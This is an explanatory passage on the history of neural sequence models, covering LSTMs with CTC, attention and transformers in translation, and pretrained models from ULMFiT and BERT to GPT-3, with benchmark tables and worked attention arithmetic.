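Bidirectional LSTMs with CTC had their first big success in reading whole lines of handwriting. Graves, Liwicki and colleagues tested one on English text, using pen movements from an electronic whiteboard and scans of handwritten forms. Their baseline was a *hidden Markov model*, the usual method at the time, which represents each letter as a chain of hidden states. It assumes that the pen's movement at any moment depends only on the current state, which makes context hard to use.

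| Input | Word accuracy, hidden Markov model | Word accuracy, LSTM with CTC |
|---|---|---|
| Pen movements | 65.0% | 79.7% |
| Scanned pages | 64.5% | 74.1% |

Accuracy here is 100% minus the word error rate, so the network made 42% fewer errors on pen movements and 27% fewer on scans. The comparison is fairly well controlled because both systems received the same preprocessed input and used the same 20,000-word dictionary and language model. The standard errors over four training runs were 0.3 and 0.8 points. The dictionary contained 94.4% of the words in the pen test, which limited the accuracy of both systems. Microsoft's commercial recognizer scored 71.3% on the same pen test, although it had different training data and a more sophisticated language model.

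This gain came from a model that could use context on both sides and a training method that did not require the letters to be separated. Scale had little to do with it. The network for pen movements had 117,681 weights, about a five-hundredth as many as AlexNet, and learned from 5,364 lines of text. People still designed the input features by hand, choosing the 25 numbers that described each pen position and the nine that described each column of pixels.

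### Speech

Recurrent networks took longer to lead in speech recognition. The usual test in early research was TIMIT, a collection of recorded sentences with phonetic transcripts. It is scored by phoneme error rate, which is calculated like word error rate but with speech sounds instead of words (*Sequence Transduction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2012). In *Phoneme recognition in TIMIT with BLSTM-CTC* (2008), a bidirectional LSTM had an error rate of 24.6%, compared with 28.6% for a basic hidden Markov model. The LSTM only roughly matched the best existing system, a committee of several classifiers with an error rate of 24.4%.

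Feed-forward networks then became more accurate than recurrent ones. These networks have no memory and label each moment from a fixed window of the surrounding sound. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) used a deep feed-forward network to cut the word error rate on telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%. By 2012, Abdel-rahman Mohamed and colleagues had reached an error rate of about 21% on TIMIT with similar networks. Graves, Mohamed and Hinton (2013) therefore began *Speech Recognition with Deep Recurrent Neural Networks* by calling the performance of recurrent networks in speech disappointing so far.

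Their own system lowered the TIMIT error to 17.7%, the best score they knew of. They stacked several LSTM layers, as other researchers had done with ordinary layers in feed-forward networks. The table shows six of the nine networks they compared. All but the third read the input in both directions.

| Network | Weights | Phoneme error |
|---|---|---|
| Three layers of plain tanh units | 3.7 million | 37.6% |
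| One LSTM layer | 3.8 million | 23.0% |
| Three LSTM layers, forwards only | 3.8 million | 19.6% |
| Three LSTM layers | 3.8 million | 18.6% |
| Five LSTM layers | 6.8 million | 18.4% |
| Three LSTM layers plus a network that predicts the next phoneme | 4.3 million | 17.7% |

The first four networks have nearly the same number of weights, so size cannot explain the differences in their scores. Replacing plain units with LSTM cells gave by far the largest improvement, 19 points. That figure probably overstates the effect of the gates, because the LSTM networks were trained with random noise added to their weights to reduce overfitting, while the plain network failed to learn with the noise and was trained without it. Going from one LSTM layer to three improved the score by 4.4 points at equal size. Reading in both directions improved it by one point, but the evidence for that gain is weak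 because Graves and colleagues trained each network only once and the test had just 24 speakers.

A single LSTM layer was only slightly better than the 2008 system, so most of the later improvement came from depth. The error fell from 24.4% to 17.7%, and feed-forward networks had already made more than half of that reduction before an LSTM set the record. Progress afterwards was slow. Five years later, Vaněk, Michálek and Psutka (2018), in *Recurrent DNNs and its Ensembles on the TIMIT Phone Recognition Task*, averaged the predictions of several recurrent networks and reached 14.8%, slightly below the lowest published error they knew of.

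Recurrent networks also helped speech recognition indirectly, by predicting words. A recognizer often cannot distinguish similar-sounding phrases by sound alone, so it uses a language model to judge which is more likely. In *Recurrent neural network based language model*, Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues (2010) used a recurrent model to rescore the 100 most promising transcripts of each sentence from an existing recognizer. Their baseline was a language model based on counts of word sequences up to five words long.

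On readings from the *Wall Street Journal*, the word error rate fell from 13.5% to 11.1%, a relative drop of 18%, when the recurrent model and the baseline were trained on the same 6.4 million words. This is the paper's headline result, but it comes from the development set, which researchers use to tune their systems. On the evaluation set, the error rate fell from 17.2% to 15.5%, a relative drop of 10%, against a baseline trained on 37 million words. On recordings of meetings, it fell from 24.1% to 22.8% when recurrent models trained on only 5.4 million words were added to a baseline trained on more than 1.3 billion.

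Mikolov and colleagues used recurrent units without gates and computed each weight update from only the error at the current step. They doubted that such a network could capture truly long context, but it reduced perplexity by almost half. Its advantage in word error rate grew with more training text, from one point at 200,000 words to 1.1 at a million and 1.8 at 6.4 million. The network trained on the most text also had more units, so data may not explain the whole trend. Computation was the limiting factor, as the most complex models took several weeks to train.

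### Translation

CTC does not work for translation, because the output can differ from the input in length and word order. The established method was *phrase-based* translation, which stores translations of short runs of words and searches for the best way to combine them. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) used a pair of recurrent networks to score phrases within a standard phrase-based system. Without the networks, that system scored 33.3 BLEU on the English-to-French test from the WMT'14 competition.

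Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, used two LSTMs to produce the whole translation. The first, the *encoder*, reads the English sentence one word at a time. Its final memory, a list of 8,000 numbers, becomes the starting memory of the second, the *decoder*. The decoder assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, the program picks one, and the decoder receives that word as its next input. This continues until the decoder produces an end marker. In practice, the program keeps several partial translations at each step and discards the least likely.

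Reversing the word order of the English sentence, with no other change, raised the score of a single network from 25.9 to 30.6 BLEU, a surprisingly large gain. If the words a, b and c translate to α, β and γ, the encoder and decoder normally process a b c α β γ, and each word is three steps from its translation. With the input reversed, they process c b a α β γ, and the distances are one, three and five. The average is still three, but the first word is next to its translation, which makes it easier for gradient descent to get started. Since this helped so much, even LSTMs must have had trouble learning across long gaps.

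Sutskever and colleagues' best score, 34.81, was 1.5 points above the phrase-based baseline. They got it by averaging five networks, and a single network scored below the baseline. The best phrase-based system in the competition scored 37.0. The neural system was at a disadvantage because it could produce only the 80,000 French words in its fixed vocabulary.

At about the same time, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, introduced attention to translation. Their encoder keeps a separate list of numbers for each source word instead of only a final memory. Before choosing each French word, a small network compares the decoder's memory s with the list h_j for each source word j and gives a score e_j. The program turns the scores into weights and takes a weighted average:

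α_j = exp(e_j) / Σ_k exp(e_k)

context = Σ_j α_j · h_j

If three source words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The decoder receives mostly information about the first word, but some about the others. This is useful for phrases such as "the man", because the French for "the" depends on the noun that follows. The network learns to compute the scores by gradient descent along with everything else, without labels showing which words correspond.

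Attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8 BLEU when both models were trained for about five days, and longer training took it to 28.5. Some of this very large gain may come from a better encoder, because the version with attention also read the source in both directions. The system was still about five points behind the phrase-based baseline, mainly because its vocabulary was only 30,000 words per language. On test sentences with no unknown words, the neural system scored 36.2 and the phrase-based one 35.6.

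*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes a larger system that combined these ideas, with eight LSTM layers in the encoder, eight in the decoder and attention between them. Plain LSTM stacks worked well up to four layers and very poorly beyond eight, so the team added residual connections, which Microsoft had introduced for image recognition the year before. To handle rare words, they split words into smaller pieces from a set of 32,000 common ones.

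The table gives scores on the same English-to-French test. The scores for the six-layer LSTM and the deeper recurrent network come from a comparison list by Wu and colleagues.

| System | One network | Several averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based baseline | 33.3 | – |
| Best phrase-based system of 2014 | 37.0 | – |
| Recurrent with attention (Bahdanau and colleagues) | 28.45 | – |
| Four-layer LSTM (Sutskever and colleagues) | 30.59 | 34.81 |
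| Six-layer LSTM that copies rare words, 2015 | 33.1 | 37.5 |
| Deeper recurrent network with attention, 2016 | 39.2 | 40.4 |
| Google's system (Wu and colleagues) | 38.95 | 40.35 |
| The same, with further training to raise BLEU | 39.92 | 41.16 |

In translation, averaged LSTMs beat the best phrase-based system by half a point in 2015, and single networks beat it in 2016. On English to German, Google's single network scored 24.6, compared with 20.7 for the phrase-based system. Before further training, Google's system was no better than another recurrent system from the same year, although that one relied on an external program to match up words.

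The further training also shows the limits of BLEU. It raised the averaged networks' BLEU score by 0.8 points, but human raters, who scored translations from 0 to 6, gave them 4.46 before the training and 4.44 after. The raters gave the phrase-based system 3.87 and human translations 4.82. The 0.6-point gap between neural and phrase-based translation is therefore much better evidence of progress than a BLEU gain of less than a point.

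Wu and colleagues report that the system reduced translation errors by about 60% compared with the phrase-based system Google was using. This figure measures how much of the gap in average ratings between the old system and human translators the new system closed, not how many fewer mistakes it made. For English to Spanish, the old system averaged 4.885, the new one 5.428 and human translators 5.504, so the new system closed 0.543 of a gap of 0.619, or 87%. It closed 58% to 83% of the gap for the other five language pairs. The test sentences were isolated, fairly simple ones from Wikipedia and news sites, so the results are weak evidence of how well the system translates longer documents.

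### Images

The parts of an image have no natural order, so a recurrent network needs a rule for which to visit first. A multidimensional LSTM starts at the top-left corner and, at each position, takes in memory from the positions to the left and above, with a separate forget gate for each. Three more copies start from the other corners, so together the four can use the whole image at every position.

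In *Offline Handwriting Recognition with Multidimensional Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves and Schmidhuber combined this design with CTC to read handwriting from raw pixels instead of hand-designed features. Although neither researcher knew Arabic, their system was 91.4% accurate on data from an Arabic recognition competition and made a third fewer errors than the winner, which was 87.2% accurate. The approach also won the Arabic contest at a 2009 conference on document analysis, according to Graves's *Offline Arabic Handwriting Recognition*.

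Recurrent networks did less well at recognizing objects. *ReNet* (Visin, Kastner and colleagues, 2015) replaced the convolution and pooling layers of an image classifier with recurrent networks that sweep across the image horizontally and vertically. Its error on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, was about 12%, when good convolutional networks were below 10%. The paper did not test the network on ImageNet.

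Image captioning combined convolutional and recurrent networks. In *Show and Tell* (2014), Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues kept the decoder from neural translation but replaced the encoder with a convolutional network trained to recognize objects. The decoder, an LSTM, turned that network's output into a sentence, one word at a time. On one set of photographs, the score on a version of BLEU that counts only single words rose from 25 to 59, while captions written by people scored about 69. The jump was large, but the task was new, earlier systems were weak, and a convolutional network analysed the images.

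*Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu, 2016) described PixelRNN, which generates images by predicting each pixel from those above it and to its left, much as a language model predicts the next word. On CIFAR-10 its loss was 3.00 bits per colour value, against 3.47 for the best earlier model. That is roughly equivalent to narrowing 256 possible values to 8 equally likely ones instead of 11. A convolutional version in the same paper was slightly worse, at 3.14 bits, but much faster to train.

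The ImageNet winners from 2012 onwards were convolutional networks. Recurrent networks set records on images mainly when the task involved a sequence, such as a line of handwriting, a caption or a series of pixels to generate.

### Fixed memory and sequential training

An encoder without attention has to fit every sentence, whether five words or fifty, into a memory of the same size. Bahdanau and colleagues found that their translations without attention got much worse as sentences got longer. One test sentence ended by saying that a doctor could admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital". The network without attention translated the first part correctly, then finished with the French for "based on his state of health". The network with attention, trained on sentences of up to 50 words, showed no decline in translation quality even on sentences longer than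 that.

Sutskever and colleagues, however, found that their LSTM had little trouble with long sentences, even without attention. Its memory held 8,000 numbers, while Bahdanau's network without attention had 1,000 units, and reversing the input also helped. The size at which a fixed memory fails therefore depends on the network and how it is trained. But any fixed memory must lose detail if the text is long enough, and a larger one needs more weights and computation even for short sentences. Attention avoids this by letting the stored information grow with the sentence, but it requires comparing every output word with every source word.

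Recurrent networks are also slow to train. A recurrent network cannot compute h_t before h_{t−1}, so it has to process the words of a training sentence in order, even though the whole sentence is available from the start. Additional chips can process other sentences or other layers at the same time, but not later words in the same layer.

An eight-layer recurrent network needs 400 updates to process a 50-word sentence. With one layer per GPU, the second layer can start on the first word as soon as the first layer has finished with it, so all 400 updates take 50 + 7 = 57 rounds. Extra GPUs may make each round shorter, but they cannot reduce the number of rounds. Real systems gained less than this example suggests. Sutskever and colleagues used eight GPUs, four for the LSTM layers and four for the output vocabulary. This raised their training speed from 1,700 to 6,300 words per second, a 3.7-fold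 increase, but training still took about ten days.

At Google, the need for parallel computation restricted the architecture. The layer above a bidirectional layer can't start until both directions have processed the whole sentence, so Wu and colleagues made only the lowest encoder layer bidirectional. They also connected attention to the lowest decoder layer, because connecting it to the top one would have prevented the decoder's layers from running in parallel. Even with these compromises, a basic English-to-French model took six days to train on 96 GPUs, which ran twelve copies of the network on eight GPUs each. Attention was the only part of Google's 2016 network that could process all the source words at once. Later recurrent designs such as xLSTM and Mamba reduce these limits on parallel computation.

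## Transformers in translation and text prediction

### Attention without recurrence

Attention began as an addition to recurrent translators, such as the one Bahdanau and colleagues built in 2014. The attention weights in that system show which English words contributed to each French word. The largest weights mostly move through the English in the same order as the French, but for "European Economic Area" they start at "Area" and move backwards, because the French is "zone économique européenne". A network with attention scored 21.5 BLEU and one without it scored 17.8, even though the first trained only on sentences of up to 30 words and the second on sentences of up to 50.

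Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, found that adding attention to recurrent networks translating between English and German raised scores by 5.0 BLEU. Their attention mechanism used only some of the source words at a time. The baseline systems already had improvements such as dropout, so a weak baseline probably doesn't explain the gain.

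These translators were still slow to train, because their recurrent parts had to process words in order. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) removed the recurrent parts. Their transformer uses attention between the two languages, as before, and also within each sentence. This second use, called *self-attention*, means that the numbers representing a word can include information from the words around it.

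Before the transformer, ByteNet and ConvS2S translated without recurrence. They used convolutional networks, which, like the transformer, process all positions at once. But a convolutional filter covers only a few neighbouring words, so information from a distant word has to pass through several layers. The number of operations needed to connect two words grows in proportion to their distance in ConvS2S, and with the logarithm of the distance in ByteNet. Self-attention connects any two words directly. Other researchers had already used it for reading comprehension and summarization, usually together with a recurrent network.

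### Attention step by step

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers. In an attention layer, it multiplies this list by three sets of learned weights to produce three new lists: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the second token's value the first one receives. The formula covers all tokens at once:

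attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables that hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per token, and d is the length of each query or key. QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. *Softmax* turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1, as in the recurrent translators.

Suppose the text is "the dog barked" and d is 2. The numbers below are invented, but a real network would compute them using learned weights.

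| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| dog | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| barked | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The output for "barked" takes four steps.

1. The dot products of its query with the three keys are 2×0 + 0×1 = 0, 2×2 + 0×0 = 4 and 2×1 + 0×1 = 2.
2. Dividing by √2 gives 0, 2.83 and 1.41.
3. The exponentials are 1, 16.92 and 4.11, which add up to 22.03. Dividing each by this total gives weights of 0.045, 0.768 and 0.187.
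4. The weighted average of the values is 0.045 × (1, 0) + 0.768 × (0, 1) + 0.187 × (1, 1) = (0.232, 0.955).

The new representation of "barked" therefore comes mostly from "dog". The same steps give the weights for the other two tokens:

```
          scores       divided by √2        weights                masked weights
          (for the, dog, barked)

the       0  2  1      0.00  1.41  0.71     0.140  0.576  0.284    1.000  0      0
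dog       2  0  2      1.41  0.00  1.41     0.446  0.108  0.446    0.804  0.196  0
barked    0  4  2      0.00  2.83  1.41     0.045  0.768  0.187    0.045  0.768  0.187
```

No row depends on another, so a computer can work out all three at the same time.

Dividing by √d keeps the weights from becoming too lopsided. If queries and keys have 64 random entries with variance 1, their dot products have a standard deviation of √64, or 8. A gap of 8 between two scores would make one weight about 3,000 times the other. The weights would then hardly respond to small changes in the scores, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the resulting tiny gradients would hinder learning. Dividing by 8 reduces the gap to 1 and the ratio to about 2.7.

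The last three columns show *masking*, which a network needs to predict the next word. During training the whole text is available, so without a mask the network could copy the answer from the next position. To prevent this, the program sets the scores for all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax. This makes their weights zero, so "dog" can use only "the" and itself.

A single attention operation blends everything a token receives into one weighted average. A transformer therefore runs several of these operations, or *heads*, in parallel, each with its own learned queries, keys and values. The 2017 base model represents each token with 512 numbers and has eight heads that work with 64 numbers each, so the total computation is about the same as for one large head. The network joins the eight outputs and multiplies them by another set of learned weights. In the trained translator,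 some heads linked a verb to distant words that completed its phrase, and others linked "its" to the noun it stood for.

Attention ignores word order. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same queries, keys and values, so each word would get the same output in both. The network needs a signal for position, and Vaswani and colleagues added one to each token's numbers at the start. The signal is made of pairs, each containing the sine and cosine of the position at a different frequency. The fastest pair is (0.84, 0.54) at position 1 and (0.91, −0.42) at position 2, and it repeats about every six positions. The slowest repeats about every 63,000 positions. Letting the network learn its own position signals worked almost equally well.

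After each attention step, a feed-forward network processes every position separately. It expands the position's 512 numbers to 2,048, applies ReLU and reduces them to 512 again. The feed-forward network holds two-thirds of the weights in an encoder layer. Residual connections run around both the attention step and the feed-forward network. The encoder and decoder have six layers each. Each decoder layer uses masked self-attention and has a second attention step that draws on the encoder's output.

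### Cost and parallel training

Self-attention computes a score for every pair of tokens, so the number of scores grows with the square of the sequence length. A 50-token sentence has 2,500 scores per head, and a 500-token passage has 250,000. Vaswani and colleagues compared the number of operations in one layer for a sequence of n tokens, each represented by d numbers. Self-attention takes on the order of n² × d operations, and a recurrent layer takes n × d². With 512 numbers per token, a 50-token sentence takes about 1.3 million operations in a self-attention layer and 13 million in a recurrent layer. The two are equal at 512 tokens, and at 5,120 tokens self-attention takes ten times as many operations. These formulas leave out the operations in the feed-forward network and those that produce queries, keys and values, which grow only in proportion to the length.

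Transformers save more time than arithmetic compared with recurrent networks. A six-layer transformer encoder needs six rounds of attention and six of feed-forward computation for a sentence of any length, while an eight-layer recurrent network needs 57 rounds for 50 words. Transformers also connect distant words more easily, because a gradient can pass between them in one attention step instead of shrinking at every word in between.

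The decoder trains in parallel too. During training the correct translation is already known, so the program feeds it in, shifted by one position, and the mask hides the words that come later. The model then computes a prediction and a loss for every position in a single pass. When it generates new text, each token depends on the ones it has already produced, so it still works one token at a time.

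GPUs are efficient at multiplying large tables of numbers, and a transformer's training consists mostly of such multiplications. This makes dot products a faster way to calculate attention scores than the small network that Bahdanau and colleagues used, even though the amount of arithmetic is similar. A transformer also processes all positions in a sequence at once during training, so developers can train one model on many more chips and use far more compute in the same number of weeks.

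### The 2017 translation results

The main results in "Attention Is All You Need" (Vaswani et al.) are BLEU scores on the 2014 English-to-German and English-to-French tests. The training sets had 4.5 million and 36 million sentence pairs. The paper lists these scores next to those of earlier systems, including the recurrent one that Google described in 2016.

| System | BLEU, German | BLEU, French | Training cost, German (10¹⁸ FLOP) | Training cost, French (10¹⁸ FLOP) |
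|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system | 24.6 | 39.92 | 23 | 140 |
| ConvS2S (convolutional) | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 | 150 |
| Mixture of experts (uses part of its weights for each input) | 26.03 | 40.56 | 20 | 120 |
| Google's recurrent system, several averaged | 26.30 | 41.16 | 180 | 1,100 |
| ConvS2S, several averaged | 26.36 | 41.29 | 77 | 1,200 |
| Transformer, base model | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
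| Transformer, big model | 28.4 | 41.8 | 23 | 23 |

On English-to-German translation, the big Transformer scored 2.4 BLEU points higher than the best earlier single model and 2.0 higher than the best earlier ensemble. The base Transformer, which trained for 12 hours on eight GPUs, also beat every earlier system. It used about a third of the lowest training compute reported for those systems.

On French, the base model scored lower than all the rivals listed. The big model's result is less clear, because its score is 41.8 in the paper's abstract and results table but 41.0 in the text. The higher score would beat every earlier system, while the lower would beat single networks but not the averaged ones. The paper's conclusion claims better results than averaged systems only for German, which fits the lower figure. The big model took less than a quarter of the computation to train that the best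 single rival did.

The training compute figures are training time multiplied by the number of GPUs and an estimate of each GPU's speed. They include time when the chips were idle, so a recurrent network can have a high figure without doing much arithmetic. This measure is sensible for a developer who pays for the chips, but it does not show how many operations each architecture needs.

Adding attention to recurrent translators raised BLEU by five points in Luong and colleagues' experiments and nine in Bahdanau and colleagues'. Removing the recurrence later added two or three more points on English-to-German translation. The baselines differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the accuracy usually credited to transformers had already come from adding attention. The transformer's clearest advantage in 2017 was that it took less computation to train.

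Vaswani and colleagues also changed one part of the base model at a time and measured BLEU on an earlier English-to-German test.

| Change to the base model | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 25.8 |
| One attention head instead of eight | 24.9 |
| 32 heads instead of eight | 25.4 |
| Keys of 16 numbers instead of 64 | 25.1 |
| Two layers instead of six | 23.7 |
| No dropout | 24.6 |
| No label smoothing | 25.3 |
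| Learned position signals | 25.7 |
| Feed-forward networks twice as wide | 26.2 |
| Big model, trained three times as long | 26.4 |

Dropout, which works with any architecture, contributed more than having several heads. Label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than certain of the correct token, added half a point of BLEU even though it made perplexity worse. None of these variants was a recurrent network trained the same way, so they show which parts of a transformer matter but not how much replacing recurrence helped. Later researchers measured that by how much more compute an older architecture needs to match a transformer.

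The architecture also did well at dividing English sentences into their grammatical parts, a task for which the team had barely tuned it. A four-layer transformer trained on only 40,000 sentences scored 91.3. An earlier recurrent network that also treated the task as a kind of translation had scored 88.3, and the best specialized system with the same training data scored 91.7.

### Pretraining on unlabelled text

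Training a network to translate requires sentences paired with their translations, and most other language tasks require examples that people have labelled. Unlabelled text is far more plentiful. *Pretraining* uses this text by first training a network to predict words. The network then applies what it has learned to another task, which may need only a few thousand labelled examples. Researchers had already been pretraining object-recognition networks on ImageNet for years.

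Pretraining worked with LSTMs before anyone tried it with transformers. In 2015, Andrew Dai and Quoc Le pretrained recurrent networks and then adapted them to new tasks. In January 2018, *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* introduced ULMFiT, a three-layer LSTM that learns to predict text and then trains further on labelled examples, a step called *fine-tuning*. With almost no changes between tasks, the same network beat specially designed systems on six kinds of text classification.

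A month later, *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018) described ELMo, which uses two-layer LSTMs to predict each word from the words before it and, separately, from the words after it. ELMo gives each word a list of numbers that depends on the whole sentence, so "bank" can have different numbers next to "river" than next to "loan". Adding these numbers to existing networks for each task improved results on several major benchmarks.

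The best-known pretrained transformers followed between 2018 and 2020. OpenAI developed the three GPT models, and Google developed BERT.

| System | Weights | Training text | What it predicts | How it takes on a new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | About 110 million | Over 7,000 unpublished books | Next token | Fine-tuning |
| BERT (2018) | 110 or 340 million | The same collection of books and English Wikipedia, 3.3 billion words | Hidden tokens | Fine-tuning |
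| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.5 billion | Millions of web pages, 40 gigabytes | Next token | Text in the prompt |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | Filtered web pages (570 gigabytes), books and Wikipedia | Next token | Instructions or examples in the prompt |

Their scores are now of historical interest. In 2026, language models built on this design write working software and solve research-level mathematics problems. Their basic training has changed less than their abilities. *A History of Large Language Models* points out that the leading models of 2025 still learned by predicting the next word, as a much smaller neural network did in 2003.

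### GPT-1 and BERT

GPT-1 uses only the transformer's decoder, without the part that draws on another sentence. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, trained this 12-layer network on passages of 512 tokens. For each new task, they added one output layer and fine-tuned the whole network. They also rewrote every task as a single sequence, for example by joining two sentences with a marker between them to test whether one follows from the other.

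The model set records on nine of twelve datasets. It raised accuracy from 77.6% to 86.5% on a test of choosing the right ending for a short story. It scored 72.8 overall on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks. The best earlier system, which used ELMo and another LSTM, scored 68.9. But on one small dataset the model did worse than a recurrent network, with 56.0% accuracy against 61.7%.

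Radford and colleagues credited the transformer with handling longer-range connections than an LSTM. But GPT-1 also learned from different text. It was trained on whole books, while ELMo was trained on a collection of about the same size whose sentences were in random order, which destroys any connection between sentences. The gain on GLUE therefore comes from some mixture of the architecture, the text and the fine-tuning method.

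GPT-1 can use only the words to the left of each position, but the meaning of a word often depends on what follows it. If a network used both sides in several layers, information about each word would indirectly reach the position where the network predicts it, and the prediction would be trivial. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) avoided this by changing the task to predicting hidden words. The program selects 15% of the tokens at random, and the network has to predict them from the rest of the text.

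In a passage of 200 tokens, BERT learns to predict about 30. The training program replaces about 24 of these with a mask marker and three with random tokens, and it leaves three unchanged. Masking all 30 would make pretraining less like later use, since real text has no mask markers. BERT also learns to predict whether one passage followed another in the original text or came from elsewhere.

The larger BERT scored 80.5 on GLUE, 7.7 points more than GPT-1. The smaller BERT is the same size as GPT-1 and has almost the same architecture apart from the mask, so comparing the three models separates the effect of size from that of the other changes. Averaged over eight of the nine GLUE tasks, GPT-1 scored 75.1, the smaller BERT 79.6 and the larger BERT 82.1. About 4.5 points of the 7.0-point gain therefore came from the new prediction task, the additional text and other training changes, and about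 2.5 came from size.

Devlin and colleagues isolated the effect of the prediction task by training two networks of the same size on the same text, one with each version of that task and both without the passage-matching task.

| Task | Predicts hidden tokens, uses both sides | Predicts next token, uses the left side |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 83.9 | 82.1 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 86.5 | 77.5 |
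| Is a review positive or negative? (SST-2) | 92.6 | 92.1 |
| Find the answer to a question in a passage (SQuAD) | 87.9 | 77.8 |

The differences are large on two tasks and small on the others. Finding an answer in a passage is especially hard for a network that reads only from left to right, because it has to mark where the answer starts before it has read the rest. Adding a bidirectional LSTM during fine-tuning raised the left-to-right network's score on that task to 84.9, recovering most of the loss.

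Larger versions of BERT were more accurate even on tasks with few labelled examples. On MRPC, which has only 3,600, accuracy rose from 79.8% to 87.8% as the network grew from three layers to 24 and the layers became wider. Earlier work with pretrained LSTMs had found mixed or no benefits from larger networks. Devlin and colleagues suspected that BERT benefited from size because they fine-tuned the whole network, whereas the earlier systems had used the pretrained part only as a source of fixed features.

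Pretrained LSTMs were still competitive on some tasks. At identifying the names of people, places and organizations, ELMo, a pretrained LSTM, scored 92.2, the larger BERT model scored 92.8, and another 2018 system scored 93.1. But BERT was easy to reuse, because anyone could download the pretrained weights and reproduce any result in the paper in a few hours on one GPU.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

Fine-tuning requires a labelled dataset for every new task. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), the GPT-2 paper, argues that nobody could create enough datasets to cover the range of language tasks. It tests whether a model can learn tasks only by predicting varied text. Web pages already contain questions with answers, articles with summaries and sentences with translations, so a model that predicts them well has to learn something about each task.

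GPT-2 was about 14 times the size of GPT-1, and its training text came from the web instead of books. It was tested on CoQA, a reading comprehension test, by having it continue a text that contained a passage and questions about it. It scored 55 on F1, which measures how far the words of an answer overlap with the correct answer. This equalled or beat three of four earlier systems, even though GPT-2 hadn't used the test's 127,000 training examples. GPT-2 could also translate a little between French and English, although filtering had left only ten megabytes of French in its training text.

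These results were interesting but weak. GPT-2 correctly answered only 4% of the questions in Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and by 2020 the best fine-tuned systems were more than 35 points ahead of it on CoQA. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tried to close this gap mainly by making the model larger.

GPT-3 has almost the same architecture as GPT-2 but 117 times as many weights. *Dive into Deep Learning* mentions only a change in the attention patterns. In some layers, each token uses only nearby tokens, which reduces the computation needed for attention. Training covered 300 billion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that is about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 14,000 times the estimate for the big 2017 translation model. No single GPU could hold the model, so the team split both the layers and the individual multiplications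 across many GPUs.

The team also prepared the training text more carefully, filtering web pages by their similarity to high-quality writing, removing near-duplicates, and adding books and Wikipedia. They sampled the better sources more often, so GPT-3's training covered Wikipedia about 3.4 times but less than half of the filtered web pages.

A user can give GPT-3 a task by putting examples in the prompt. If the prompt lists "sea – mer", "house – maison" and "bread –", the most likely continuation is "pain". The weights do not change, and the model still only predicts the next token. The prompt can hold up to 2,048 tokens, enough for 10 to 100 examples of a typical task. Brown and colleagues measured accuracy with no examples, with one, and with as many as helped.

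| Test | Best earlier system | No examples | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 68.0% | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 68.0% | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 45.5% | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 44.5% | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% |
| StoryCloze (ending of a story) | 91.8% | 83.2% | 84.7% | 87.7% |
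| HellaSwag (ending of a story or instructions) | 85.6% | 78.9% | 78.1% | 79.3% |

GPT-3 set records on two of these six tests. On the other four it scored below systems fine-tuned for the task, though most of its scores were close enough to be useful without a labelled training set. On the three tests of factual questions, the best earlier system could also look up text, while GPT-3 relied only on information stored in its weights.

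Examples in the prompt help partly by showing what kind of answer the test requires. On LAMBADA the missing word always ends the sentence, but without examples nothing indicates this, so a language model may predict a word that continues the sentence. Several examples fixed the problem, while a single one made the results worse. The effect also depended on model size. Prompts with several examples raised GPT-3's accuracy by about ten points but lowered that of the smallest model in the study, which had 125 million weights, by almost 20.

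*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a summary of a discussion among people from several fields, says participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more text. Performance on most tasks improved fairly smoothly with size across the eight models that Brown and colleagues trained.

Some of GPT-3's scores may be too high because its training text came from the web, where test questions and answers also appear. OpenAI tried to remove the overlap, but a bug left some in place, and retraining would have cost too much. OpenAI found little effect on most tests, including LAMBADA, even though a substantial minority of LAMBADA's passages seemed to be in the training text. It left out several standard tests of text prediction because the model had trained on the Wikipedia articles used in them.

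GPT-3 also did poorly on some tasks even when given many examples. It struggled to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and it struggled with some reading-comprehension tests. One of these was RACE, a set of English exams for Chinese schoolchildren, on which GPT-1 had set a record after fine-tuning.

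## Transformers for images and newer recurrent networks for text

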